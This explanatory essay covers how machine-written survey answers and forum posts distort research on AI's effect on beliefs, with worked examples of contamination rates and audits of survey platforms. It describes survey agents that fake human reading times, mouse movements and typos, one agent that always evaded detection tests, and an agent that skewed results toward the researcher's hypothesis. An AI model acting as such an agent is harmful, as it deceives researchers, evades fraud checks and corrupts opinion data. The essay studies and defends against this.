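# Measuring how AI changes people's beliefs when the evidence may be machine-written

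## What is being measured, and how machine-written evidence gets in

Researchers who study AI and belief want to know whether people think differently after they talk to an AI system, write with one or read its output. These systems are mostly chatbots, which answer questions and draft text on request. In a Pew Research Center survey, 49% of American adults said they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). To find out whether people's opinions have changed, researchers mostly have to ask them questions or read what they post online, but a chatbot can also write the answers and the posts.

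### The effect of AI on a belief

The effect of AI on a person's belief is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is the belief after exposure to an AI system and Y₀ is what the belief would have been without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so researchers have to estimate the missing one. In a randomised experiment, they assign exposure at random and use the unexposed group's average belief to estimate what the exposed group's average would have been without exposure.

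In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a reply of at least five sentences to a social media post about whether social media is good for society. Some participants wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, while a control group wrote without an assistant. The assistant's slant shifted both what people wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Without the control group, the researchers would have known only what people thought after using the assistant, and would have had no baseline to compare it with.

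The definition is about beliefs, but researchers only have people's statements. Machine-written evidence misleads researchers because a person's wording can change while their belief stays the same.

### Survey answers, forum posts and testimonials

Researchers normally use survey answers to estimate how common a view is in a population or, in an experiment, how far two groups differ. Both uses assume that people gave the answers. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), the code of the American association of opinion researchers, states that respondents "are human beings" and requires anyone who includes AI-generated cases in a study to label them. That rule covers "silicon sampling", in which a company deliberately asks a model what the public would think, but it offers little protection to a researcher who does not know that a model supplied the answers.

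Forum posts are useful because people write them without being prompted by a researcher. People describe a change of mind in their own words, often with detail that a questionnaire would miss. A post is normally evidence that somebody holds a view or had an experience, but it is poor evidence of how many people share it, since posters are self-selected.

Testimonials are narrower. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) define a testimonial as advertising that its audience will probably take for the views or experiences of someone who has used the product. In research on AI and belief, the word also covers unpaid first-person accounts of what a chatbot did for or to the writer. Such an account usually contains its own comparison ("I used to think..."), so Y₁ and Y₀ both come from the same person's memory. At best, it shows that such an effect can happen to a real person.

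### Bad data before AI models

Survey researchers have long dealt with worthless answers from scripted bots and from careless humans, who click through without reading. Scripted bots are simple programs that fill in fields by fixed rules, and they often enter gibberish or repeat the same text. Pollsters call the bots and some of the careless humans "bogus respondents", meaning survey takers who answer without regard to the truth, usually to collect the payment.

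Bots and human survey respondents have never been easy to tell apart. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a test by Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey platform CloudResearch, and his team. They showed respondents with a history of poor data on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. Among these respondents, 96% gave the Indian name. Video interviews then confirmed that many apparent bots were people abroad, often with little English, who were taking surveys for money.

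Both kinds of bad answer tended to look bad, and researchers' checks relied on that. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, states the assumption as "a coherent response is a human response" and argues that it no longer holds. The essay *Who Answered This Survey?* compares a bored respondent in 2016, who ticked the same box all the way down and typed a few words, with one in 2026, who can submit a flawless paragraph with even less effort.

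### Grades of AI involvement

The lightest form of machine involvement is the polished answer, which a person writes and then has a model tidy or translate. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) built a test collection of such answers for *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*. They define this revision as a rewrite for style that keeps the respondent's meaning, opinions and concrete details. The motive is often innocent, as when someone is answering in a second language.

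A pasted answer is one the person gets by copying the question into a chatbot and submitting the reply. If the person gives the model only the question and doesn't check the reply against their own view, the answer is plausible but not based on anyone's experience. Polished and pasted answers are both AI-assisted, meaning a person submits them and a model wrote or rewrote some of the words.

A survey agent is an AI program that fills in a whole questionnaire. *Who Answered This Survey?* describes a hypothetical store manager who opens a survey that pays $2.50 after a long shift, reaches the first open-ended question, and tells the agent in his browser to do the rest. Westwood built a more elaborate agent for his experiments. One layer reads each page and enters the responses, simulating reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other chooses the answers, using an invented demographic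 profile and a record of its previous answers.

Agents that operate inside a panel are different because they hold their own accounts and take survey after survey with no human involved. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that such an agent must build a credible account history and pass device checks, identity checks and comparisons across many surveys. Litman illustrates the difference in difficulty by comparing an agent taking its maker's own survey to robbing a piggy bank, and one intercepting surveys on a commercial platform to robbing a bank vault. Researchers still disagree about how often each kind of machine response occurs and whether published warnings have conflated them.

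*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum of increasing automation with no clear cut-offs, and one respondent may well use an LLM to polish the first answer and paste in its output for the second. Because a study of belief depends on responses that report real people's views, the contamination rate is the share of a dataset's responses or posts that do not report a real person's own view. A faithfully polished answer does not count toward this rate, even though it is machine-written. Every answer from an agent with its own panel account counts. A pasted answer counts only if the person who submitted it does not hold the view it expresses.

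### Opt-in and probability panels

How easily the heavier grades of machine-written evidence get into a survey depends on how the survey finds its respondents. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, usually for pay. A probability panel recruits at random from a list, such as all home addresses in a country, so each person on the list has a known chance of selection and nobody can volunteer.

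Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with its head of survey methods, Courtney Kennedy, compares what a cheater could earn on opt-in panels and on Pew's probability panel. Someone who runs five bot accounts on opt-in panels, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could in theory collect $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, each of which pays about $11, so cheating with AI would bring in about $22 a month. Pew has an interest in the comparison because it runs a probability panel, but the incentives do differ in the way it describes.

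Random recruitment is far better at keeping out fake people than AI-written answers. Kennedy concedes that a genuine panel member can still paste an answer from a chatbot, but argues that this cannot happen at scale through fake accounts. Opt-in panels can give results close to those of probability panels when the question is the overall opinion of all adults, but they are unreliable for young adults and for rare behaviours and beliefs. A life-changing encounter with a chatbot is probably rare, so it is probably among the things opt-in panels measure worst.

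AAPOR requires researchers who use probability samples to report an estimate of sampling error (the margin of error). Those who use opt-in samples may report a measure of precision only if they describe the statistical model behind it in detail.

### Sensitivity and false positive rate

Any test for machine-written answers will miss some of them and wrongly flag some human-written ones. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written answers that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written answers that it flags. Making a test stricter, so that it flags more answers, usually raises both.

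Wang and colleagues measured these rates for survey agents that imitated real respondents. Their method, which looks at patterns across all of a respondent's answers, caught 27.7% of the agents at a 5% false positive rate. The best existing text detectors caught 12.0%. The table applies the better result to an imaginary survey of 1,000 respondents, 100 of them agents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
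|---|---|---|---|
| Survey agents | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Humans | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 73 | 927 | 1,000 |

Of the 73 flagged respondents, 45 are human. The test wrongly flags only one human in twenty, but humans outnumber agents nine to one. Deleting everyone flagged lowers the contamination rate only from 10% to about 8%.

At a more cautious setting, with a false positive rate of 1%, the same method caught 15.5% of agents. Here it would remove about 16 agents and 9 humans, so most of the deletions would be correct, but 84 agents would stay in the data. The right setting for a study depends on whether losing a real person or keeping a fake one does more harm to the estimate.

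### AI as both the cause and the author

In most surveys, such as one on housing costs, a chatbot that writes a respondent's answers spoils the data but is unrelated to the topic. In a study of AI and belief, the chatbot is also the suspected cause of the belief changes being measured. The heaviest users have had the most exposure and are also the most used to letting a chatbot write for them. Machine-written answers are therefore likely to be most common among the respondents whose beliefs matter most to the study.

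*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) discusses a survey that asked respondents to describe a specific occasion when they had used an AI tool for a programming task at work. One answer, about using ChatGPT to rewrite some code more efficiently, was probably itself written by AI. The evidence was close similarity between answers and an AI detector's score, which is not proof. The answer might be a true story in a model's words, or a story that never happened.

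Answering through a chatbot also exposes the participant to AI. A control participant who asks a model for help with the final question has received some of the treatment, and their opinion may change before the researcher can record it.

### Three readings of one post

Suppose a forum post reads "my chatbot changed how I see the world". Even if the researcher somehow knows for certain that an AI model wrote it, three very different possibilities remain.

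The person whose change of belief a post describes may not exist. Someone running a batch of accounts may have generated the post, in which case no belief changed. A post by a real account holder who made up a change of belief belongs in the same category, since nobody had the experience.

Another possibility is that a real person changed their mind and had AI put it into words. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, then gave each of them an AI version based on their own rating, notes or paragraph and asked them to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed the AI text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion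 better. Yet readers who did not know which text was which rated the writers of the AI versions 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. In that case, the post reports a real change but may overstate it, for example if a model turned "gave me a few things to think about" into "changed how I see the world".

The remaining possibility is that AI supplied the belief along with the words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions with an assistant deliberately set up to take sides, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought, and the writers then built on them. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that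 people had accepted directly. The writers did not notice the influence and felt fully in control. An ordinary assistant may steer people less, but if a post did come about this way, its author would sincerely endorse it, and the post would be an example of the effect being studied.

Only inventing a person or an experience is plain fraud. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) similarly forbids materially misrepresenting whether the person giving a review or testimonial exists, whether they had experience with the product, or what that experience was. But FTC staff guidance allows a business to supply the wording of a testimonial if it has a reasonable basis for thinking the text is truthful about that person's experience. A survey respondent who pastes an AI answer after promising not to has broken the study's rules, and the answer may be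 useless, but the respondent exists and may hold the view.

Even a perfect text detector cannot separate these cases, because a model wrote the words in all of them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that each study must specify its "target cognitive system", in effect whether it means to measure a person alone or a person together with their AI tools. A study of belief effects aims to measure the person's own views, including any that began with a chatbot and that the person now holds. Deleting every AI-written text would remove the invented people, but also real people who rely on a chatbot so heavily that they have it write their answers about their own convictions. Some of these are likely to be the people it has influenced most.

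## How machine-written answers distort an estimated effect

The damage that machine-written answers do depends on how they differ between the groups a study compares. Take an experiment with an exposed group and a control group, and suppose the contamination rate, p, is the same in both. Each group's average is then a blend of human and machine answers. Subtracting the control group's average from the exposed group's gives:

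estimated effect = (1 − p) × human effect + p × machine effect

The human effect is the difference between the groups among people who answered for themselves. The machine effect is the same difference among the contaminated responses, and it doesn't reflect anyone changing their mind. If p is the share of responses that are contaminated, the error in the estimate is p × (machine effect − human effect). When there is any contamination, the error disappears only if machine answers shift between the groups exactly as much as people's answers do. The same formula applies to careless human answers, because they don't report a view either.

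### Answers unrelated to the treatment

If the contaminated answers are random, they have the same average in both groups, so the effect among them is zero. A true effect of 4 percentage points would then be estimated as 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points with 10% contamination and 2.8 points with 30%. A model that gave the same bland reply in both groups would shrink the estimate just as much as random clicking. The study also loses statistical power. Detecting a 3.6-point effect as reliably as a 4-point one takes about 23% more respondents.

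This error is not very worrying, because a researcher who still finds an effect can argue that the real one is probably larger. Westwood describes the older bots and inattentive humans as random noise that makes effects harder to detect.

Careless answers are not always random, though. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024. One question asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the country legally, and a random half of respondents saw the two answers in reverse order. The order should make almost no difference to people who read the question. Yet 43% chose "should not be allowed" when it came first and 34% when it came second, a gap of 9 points. When Mercer removed the 18% of respondents who had claimed to have done something virtually impossible, the gap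 fell to 4 points. The mixture formula then gives a gap of roughly 30 points among the people he removed. This estimate is rough because he weighted the two samples separately, but it is far enough from zero that many of these respondents were evidently picking whichever answer came first.

Random answers can also lower the estimated effect by more than the formula suggests. When a real person pastes in an answer that isn't their view, the study loses their actual view, which a chatbot may have shifted a lot. Suppose exposure shifts the views of 90% of participants by 4 points and those of the other 10%, who let a chatbot answer for them, by 12 points. The true average effect is 4.8 points. If the second group's answers are random, the study finds 3.6 points, which is a quarter too low rather than the tenth the formula suggests.

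### Answers that confirm the hypothesis

A survey agent reads the material that the researcher shows it, so its answers can depend on the treatment. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, warn that models may respond in systematically different ways across experimental conditions because of patterns learned in training. If those differences are in the direction the researcher expects, the machine effect is larger than the human one and contamination inflates the estimate. Psychologists call the human version a demand effect, in which participants work out what the researcher hopes to find and shift their answers towards it.

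In a similar test, Westwood gave his survey agent a well-known political science experiment that asks respondents whether they would support a US military strike on a country. Some are told the country is a democracy and others that it is not, and the hypothesis is that people are more willing to attack a non-democracy. The agent answered as 300 invented people, and after it had given its opinion, Westwood asked it to guess the purpose of the study.

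The AI respondent predicted the direction of the hypothesis correctly in over 84% of trials. Its support for a strike was 57% when the target was a non-democracy and 23% when it was a democracy, a gap of about 34 points. Westwood took the human figures from an earlier replication of the same experiment in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018). Support there was 50% for a non-democracy and 41% for a democracy, a gap of about 9 points.

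If agents like this one supplied 10% of the answers and humans the rest, the estimate would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points, which is over a quarter too high. The original experiment, which other researchers published in 2013, found a gap of about 12 points among humans, so the contaminated result would look like a successful replication. The agent's individual answers would not stand out either, because it did not endorse the hypothesis every time and its opinions varied with the person it was playing. Westwood concludes that no simple rule, such as dropping extreme answers, would clean the data.

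Humans seem to be much worse at giving answers that fit the researchers' hypothesis. Mummolo and Peterson ran five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. On average, knowing the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. Even paying people to answer as the researchers hoped did not produce a consistent shift. One reason they give is that a participant in this kind of experiment sees only one version of the question. To help the researchers, the participant would have to spot which part of the survey is the experiment, imagine the version other people saw, and work out which answer supports the theory. A language model may do this easily, particularly when the experiment is famous.

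The experiment does not show whether guessing the hypothesis caused the large gap. Unlike Mummolo and Peterson, who varied what their participants knew about the study, Westwood did not vary what the agent knew. The agent may have exaggerated a pattern that was common in its training data and then, when asked, described that pattern as the study's purpose. The estimate is equally wrong either way, but the explanation affects which studies are at risk. If the cause is familiarity with published results, studies that test unfamiliar hypotheses might be unaffected. If the cause is inference from the questionnaire, a study that shows people a chatbot and then asks whether their views have changed is at high risk, because its purpose is easy to guess.

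The size of the effect is also uncertain. In all his main experiments, Westwood used one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to answer as invented respondents. To save time, he generated the answers directly from the model without passing them through a survey page. He ran no human sample alongside them, so he compared the model's answers with those people had given years earlier. In a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent's answers favoured the hypothesis by only 3 points more than human answers had. If such answers made up 10% of a sample, they would move the estimate by 0.3 points, which few studies could detect.

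Rothschild and colleagues object that nobody has shown that real panels contain enough agents to affect a result. They also criticize Westwood for withholding his code. According to his manuscript, the code that generates the answers is public, and he held back only the scripts that submit them to a survey platform. Other researchers can therefore repeat the demand experiment with different models. But the 11.5-point figure is still a calculation of what would happen at 10% contamination, and no one has observed it in a survey.

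Studies that use models as stand-ins for human participants give some idea of how much machine-written answers can distort an estimated effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three models answer as each of the 59,508 people in an experiment across 62 countries, where participants had seen either one of 11 messages about climate change or none. The models predicted individual answers about as accurately as two standard regression methods did. But their estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Choosing the prompt that made individual answers most realistic usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

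A researcher who finds the answers in a dataset realistic has therefore learned little about the machine effect. If 10% of the answers are machine-written, a machine effect that is 9 points off moves the estimate by 0.9 points, which is serious if the true effect is 2 or 3 points. The models were small and fairly old (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and their errors were larger for what people did than for what they believed. They also overstated the link between belief and action, with a correlation of at least 0.39 among the simulated respondents compared with 0.11 among the humans. A study of whether people act on what a chatbot has persuaded them of could therefore find a connection that came largely from the machine answers.

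The machine effect also depends on the model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave several models the same survey experiment on how accurate people think a claim is. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the sizes varied from one model to another. A researcher who doesn't know which models respondents used therefore can't look up the machine effect to put in the formula.

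### Unequal contamination between groups

So far we have assumed that both groups have the same contamination rate. Random assignment makes that likely at the start of an experiment. But many studies of AI and belief compare heavy chatbot users with light ones, and the heavy users probably submit more machine-written answers. Contamination can then create a measured difference between groups that hold the same views.

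In a hypothetical survey of 500 heavy AI users and 1,500 light users, 20% of the answers in the heavy-use group and 2% in the light-use group are machine-written. In both groups, 10% of humans hold some belief, such as that a chatbot can be conscious. Half of the machine-written answers endorse it.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People answering for themselves | 400 | 1,470 |
| of whom hold the belief (10%) | 40 | 147 |
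| Machine answers | 100 | 30 |
| of which endorse the belief (50%) | 50 | 15 |
| Total endorsing | 90 of 500 | 162 of 1,500 |
| Share the survey reports | 18% | 10.8% |

The survey shows a gap of 7.2 points where the true gap is zero. When both groups of humans hold the belief equally often, the false gap equals the difference in contamination rates multiplied by the difference between machine and human endorsement, here 18% × 40 points. The overall contamination rate is only 6.5%, which many researchers would accept. A standard significance test would rule out chance quite easily. A larger sample would make the result look even more certain, because it would reduce sampling error but not the error from machine-written answers.

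Machine answers can also create a false gap in the opposite direction. If they never endorsed the belief, the measured rate would be 8% for heavy users and 9.8% for light users, and heavy use would appear to protect people slightly.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found a gap of this kind in real data. They gave the same survey, which included tests for AI agents, to people in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of responses failed at least one AI test, compared with 2.4% in person. Without the responses that failed a test, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

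About three-quarters of the original gap disappeared when the failed responses were removed, but part of what disappeared may have been genuine. Some of those responses may have come from real people who pasted their answers, and people who use AI to fill in surveys presumably consider this more acceptable than others do. Removing so many responses also gave the test less power to detect any real difference that remained.

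Bogus respondents can also distort the estimate when a survey relies on self-reported AI use, because they can misstate both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Suppose 100 of 2,000 respondents answer yes to every question. Among the 1,900 genuine respondents, 20% are heavy AI users, and 10% of both heavy and light users hold the belief. The survey would find the belief in 29% of self-described heavy users and 10% of the others, because all 100 bogus respondents would be counted as heavy users who hold the belief. School surveys have had this problem for years. *Family Characteristics, Transgender Identity and Emotional Symptoms in Adolescence* describes how some teenagers jokingly claim both to belong to a minority and to have many problems, which makes the link between the two look far too strong.

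An experiment avoids the yes-saying problem because the researcher assigns people to groups. But machine-written answers can still be more common in one group than another if the treatment changes how people answer. For example, participants who have just spent ten minutes with a chatbot may be more likely to ask it for help with the questions that follow.

### Rare beliefs

Many of the claims people most want to check about AI and belief concern small minorities, such as users who come to think that a chatbot is divine or has chosen them for a mission. For the percentage of people who hold such a belief, the mixture formula becomes (1 − p) × the true share + p × the share of bogus responses that are "yes", where p is the share of all responses that are bogus. If 1% of people hold the belief, 5% of responses are bogus and half of those are "yes", the survey estimate is 0.95% + 2.5% = 3.45%.

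The belief appears more than three times as common as it is, and nearly three-quarters of the apparent believers are bogus, which spoils any further analysis of them. A researcher who then asks how old the believers are, or which chatbot they use, is mostly describing people who clicked through the survey for money. The same contamination barely changes the estimate for a common belief, raising a true 40% to 40.5%.

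However, machine-written answers can distort estimates of even common beliefs if the answers lean strongly one way. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents, all favouring one candidate, would have changed which candidate was ahead. Similarly, a few dozen answers with a consistent slant could turn a small positive effect in a persuasion study into a negative one.

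The best evidence on rare beliefs comes from before survey agents were a practical concern. In December 2023 an opt-in poll reported that 20% of American adults under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth", and the figure made headlines. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, published in March 2024, reports that when Pew asked 5,140 members of its probability panel the same question in the same format, 3% of adults under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. In the opt-in poll, 48% of young adults said abortion should be always illegal or legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's panel.

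Bogus respondents could raise the estimate from 3% to 20% if they made up about 36% of the respondents who said they were under 30 and half of them agreed with the statement. If all of them agreed, about 18% would be enough. Both shares are high, but Pew had already found signs of bogus answers on that scale. In February 2022 it asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which close to 0% of the population has. Among those who said they were under 30, 12% said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else.

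In Mercer's November 2024 survey, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had invented. Before any screening, 7% of all adults answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, compared with 10% of those aged 18 to 29 and 13% of Hispanic respondents. These figures don't mean that young or Hispanic people lie in surveys, because bogus respondents often claim to belong to these groups. Mercer suggests two reasons for this. Researchers want more young and Hispanic respondents, so claiming to be one helps a person qualify for paid surveys. Hispanic ethnicity is also often a yes/no question, and people who answer yes to everything will answer yes to that too. Researchers studying the effects of AI are likely to look at young adults, a group in which this problem is worse than average.

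Part of the gap on Holocaust denial may have other causes. The two surveys recruited people differently, and a sample of volunteers can differ from the public even if everyone in it is honest. Pew also criticized the question, because people tend to agree with statements when they are unsure and the word "myth" is ambiguous. But Pew used the same wording in its own survey, so the wording alone can't explain such a large gap.

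Most of the people behind these numbers were probably not using AI. Mercer classed only 1% of the open-ended answers in his survey as probably machine-written, though he notes that he may have missed subtler ones. Survey agents may also behave differently from people who say yes to everything. They raise the estimate if they endorse the belief more often than people do, and lower it if they endorse it less often. Westwood's agent denied every impossible claim he put to it. If 5% of answers came from agents like that, the estimate for a belief held by 1% of people would fall to 0.95%. But when a belief is that rare, only a small share of agents need to endorse it to raise the estimate. If one agent in ten guessed that the researcher was looking for believers and claimed to be one, the same 5% contamination would raise the estimate to 1.45%.

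### Errors that cancel

A dataset can give an accurate overall figure and still contain false answers. Mercer's respondents also reported how they had voted in the 2024 presidential election. Before any screening, Trump and Harris were tied at 48%, close to Trump's actual win of about 2 points. After Mercer removed the respondents who had claimed impossible things, Harris led by 3 points.

The genuine respondents in his sample leaned too far towards Harris, but the bogus respondents' answers had masked this. Those who answered yes to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points, whichever candidate was listed first. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, respondents of the same kind had favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer attributes this to many of them naming whoever won. In a study of AI, a widely reported opinion about chatbots might attract bogus answers in the same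 way.

### Closed questions and free text

How much this matters depends on the answers a study collects. In *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) re-examined four of their own surveys of students and software developers, run mainly through the recruitment platform Prolific. Two researchers read the open-ended answers and marked those that looked machine-written, mostly because they told different stories with nearly the same structure and phrasing. The team then analysed each survey with and without the suspicious respondents.

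Results from the multiple-choice questions generally stayed stable, although some figures for particular groups moved moderately. The mixture formula predicts this when contamination is modest and the suspicious respondents choose roughly the same options as everyone else. The open-ended results changed more. Some themes became more or less prominent, and the evidence behind the researchers' interpretations was different. One question asked developers to describe a time they had used a language model, much as a study of AI and belief might ask people how a chatbot changed their mind. In this kind of analysis, a whole theme can be based on a handful of vivid accounts, so a few invented ones have more influence than they would on a percentage.

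The comparison measures only the effect of removing the answers that two readers found suspicious. Any convincing machine-written answers stayed in both versions of the data, so the comparison could not detect their effect on the estimate.

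## How much survey and forum evidence is machine-written

A researcher needs a value for p, the contamination rate, to work out how far machine-written answers could have moved a result. Published figures run from under 0.1% to well over half. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because researchers counted different things: surveys that software seems to have completed, people who admit to using a chatbot, people who copy or paste, and posts that a text detector flags. None of these figures is strictly a contamination rate, because nobody checked whether the machine-written answers matched what the person thought.

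### Surveys completed by software

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (April 2026), Andrew Gordon, a researcher at the survey platform Prolific, and his colleagues gave the same survey to 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms and looked for AI agents among them. They flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of the roughly 4,800 others, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

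The tool behind these figures, which Prolific developed, looks for signs of automation in the respondent's browser environment. The team first tested it on 125 surveys completed by five AI agents, 25 each, and 124 completed by people. It flagged every AI completion and no human ones. With only 124 people in the test, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, so a platform where the tool flags under 1% of responses may have no agents. The test also doesn't show how well the tool would catch agents that work differently from those five.

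Prolific funded the study and has an interest in the answer. Two of the study's authors work for the company and a third used to advise it. The academics on the team told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them. Westwood turned down an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and objected that nobody can verify the results, because the company has not made its checker available to outside researchers. In *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, Gordon invited Westwood to run his agent against the checker. That would add a sixth agent to the test, but it would not let outsiders inspect the tool or repeat the survey.

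The flagged responses probably did not come from advanced AI. They were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas three chatbots that Gordon and colleagues ran through the same survey outperformed humans on nearly every measure. The researchers conclude that they mostly caught old-fashioned scripted bots. If so, the 16% flagged on Mechanical Turk would tend to add noise to an experiment, unlike Westwood's agent, which gave answers that favored the hypothesis.

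Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, found higher rates. They counted a response as potential AI if it failed any of five tests, including ones based on typing patterns, hidden instructions and unusual knowledge. Besides the 41% on Mechanical Turk, the failure rates were 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 11.8% on Cint Theorem, 14.3% on Clickworker and 19.6% on Qualtrics panels. The samples were small. Prolific's 6.0% is 12 people out of 200, which is not statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% failure rate among people who took the survey in person.

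People who pasted in text probably account for part of the difference between the two audits. Someone who copies a chatbot's reply into the survey may fail a typing test, but they are still a human using an ordinary browser. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people who looked up answers or pasted text could have failed their tests.

They doubt that many sophisticated agents slipped through. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that always escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, and it took nearly three times as long as a person. The expense will deter fewer people as models get cheaper. CloudResearch, which runs survey panels and competes with Prolific, reports that it has already found genuine AI agents in its data, at a rate of less than 0.1%, and it expects capable agents to become cheaper and easier to use. That rate is the company's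 own count and includes only the agents its monitoring catches.

Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its high rates of machine-written responses now matter mostly for judging existing studies.

### People who use a chatbot for some of their answers

AI-assisted answers are much more common than answers from survey agents. For *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed about 800 people on Prolific in 2024, and 34% said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers promised participants that admitting this would not affect their eligibility for future studies. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about a quarter of the sample used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% used it very often.

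The most common reason people gave was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many of their answers may therefore have reflected their own views, and those would not count as contamination. The 34% is also a share of people rather than of answers, and 40% of these people had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. Someone who had used a chatbot once, months earlier, would count the same as someone who used it every day.

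A higher figure, 45%, comes from a Prolific pilot study by Rilla and colleagues. Their 2025 preprint describes "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". A feature in Nature reported this as up to 45% of responses being copied and pasted from a language model's output. The version published in 2026 is more careful. In the pilot, the researchers tracked copying and pasting on a page with one open-ended question, and 45% of participants did one or both. Some of the answers were plainly machine-written, but the 45% would also include anyone who copied the question into a translation tool or pasted in their own draft.

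In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added bot checks. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% repeated a word that the researchers had hidden on the page where only software would read it. But a few participants who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers. The 45% is the share of participants who might have used a chatbot on one question in one unprotected pilot, so it should not be used as an estimate of how many Prolific answers are machine-written.

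*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of how often participants use AI to complete online studies. People who used ChatGPT at least weekly donated their chat histories, and the researchers matched these to a research platform's records of the studies each person had completed. The data covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. Only 1% of submissions showed AI help, and the share did not detectably rise over more than three years. However, 68% of the participants had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

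In a separate survey of 2,500 workers on the same platform, one in eight admitted they had ever used AI on a study. The gap between that figure and 68% does not prove that people lied, because the 68% comes from a group made up entirely of regular ChatGPT users, and many people in the survey presumably were not.

The 1% estimate could be too low, because ChatGPT histories don't show answers that people got from other chatbots, and workers who cheat a lot may have been less willing to donate their histories. But the sample included only regular ChatGPT users, which should make the rate higher than it is among workers in general.

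Half of the assisted submissions involved questions with a fixed range of answers, which the platform's AI detector does not cover, so using a multiple-choice survey does not necessarily keep out AI-assisted answers. Researchers also approved and paid for assisted work about as often as other work, even when they had prohibited AI. Many researchers require a high approval rating when they recruit, but this therefore does little to exclude people who use chatbots.

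### How all the figures can be right

The same people can have an AI-use rate of 34% or 1%, depending on whether one counts people or submissions. Suppose 1,000 people each take 150 surveys. Of these people, 290 use a chatbot on two surveys each, 50 use one on 20 surveys each, and the rest never do. If asked, 34% would truthfully say they had used AI, but only 1,580 of the 150,000 submissions, about 1%, involve it. The 50 heaviest users account for 63% of those 1,580 submissions, close to what Guntuku found, where 5% of workers produced 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. Nobody in this example uses a survey agent, so a perfect agent detector would report 0%.

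The rate of machine-written answers in a particular study can be far from the average. If people mostly use chatbots for questions that need long answers, a study with an essay question could have many times the average rate, while most other studies have almost none.

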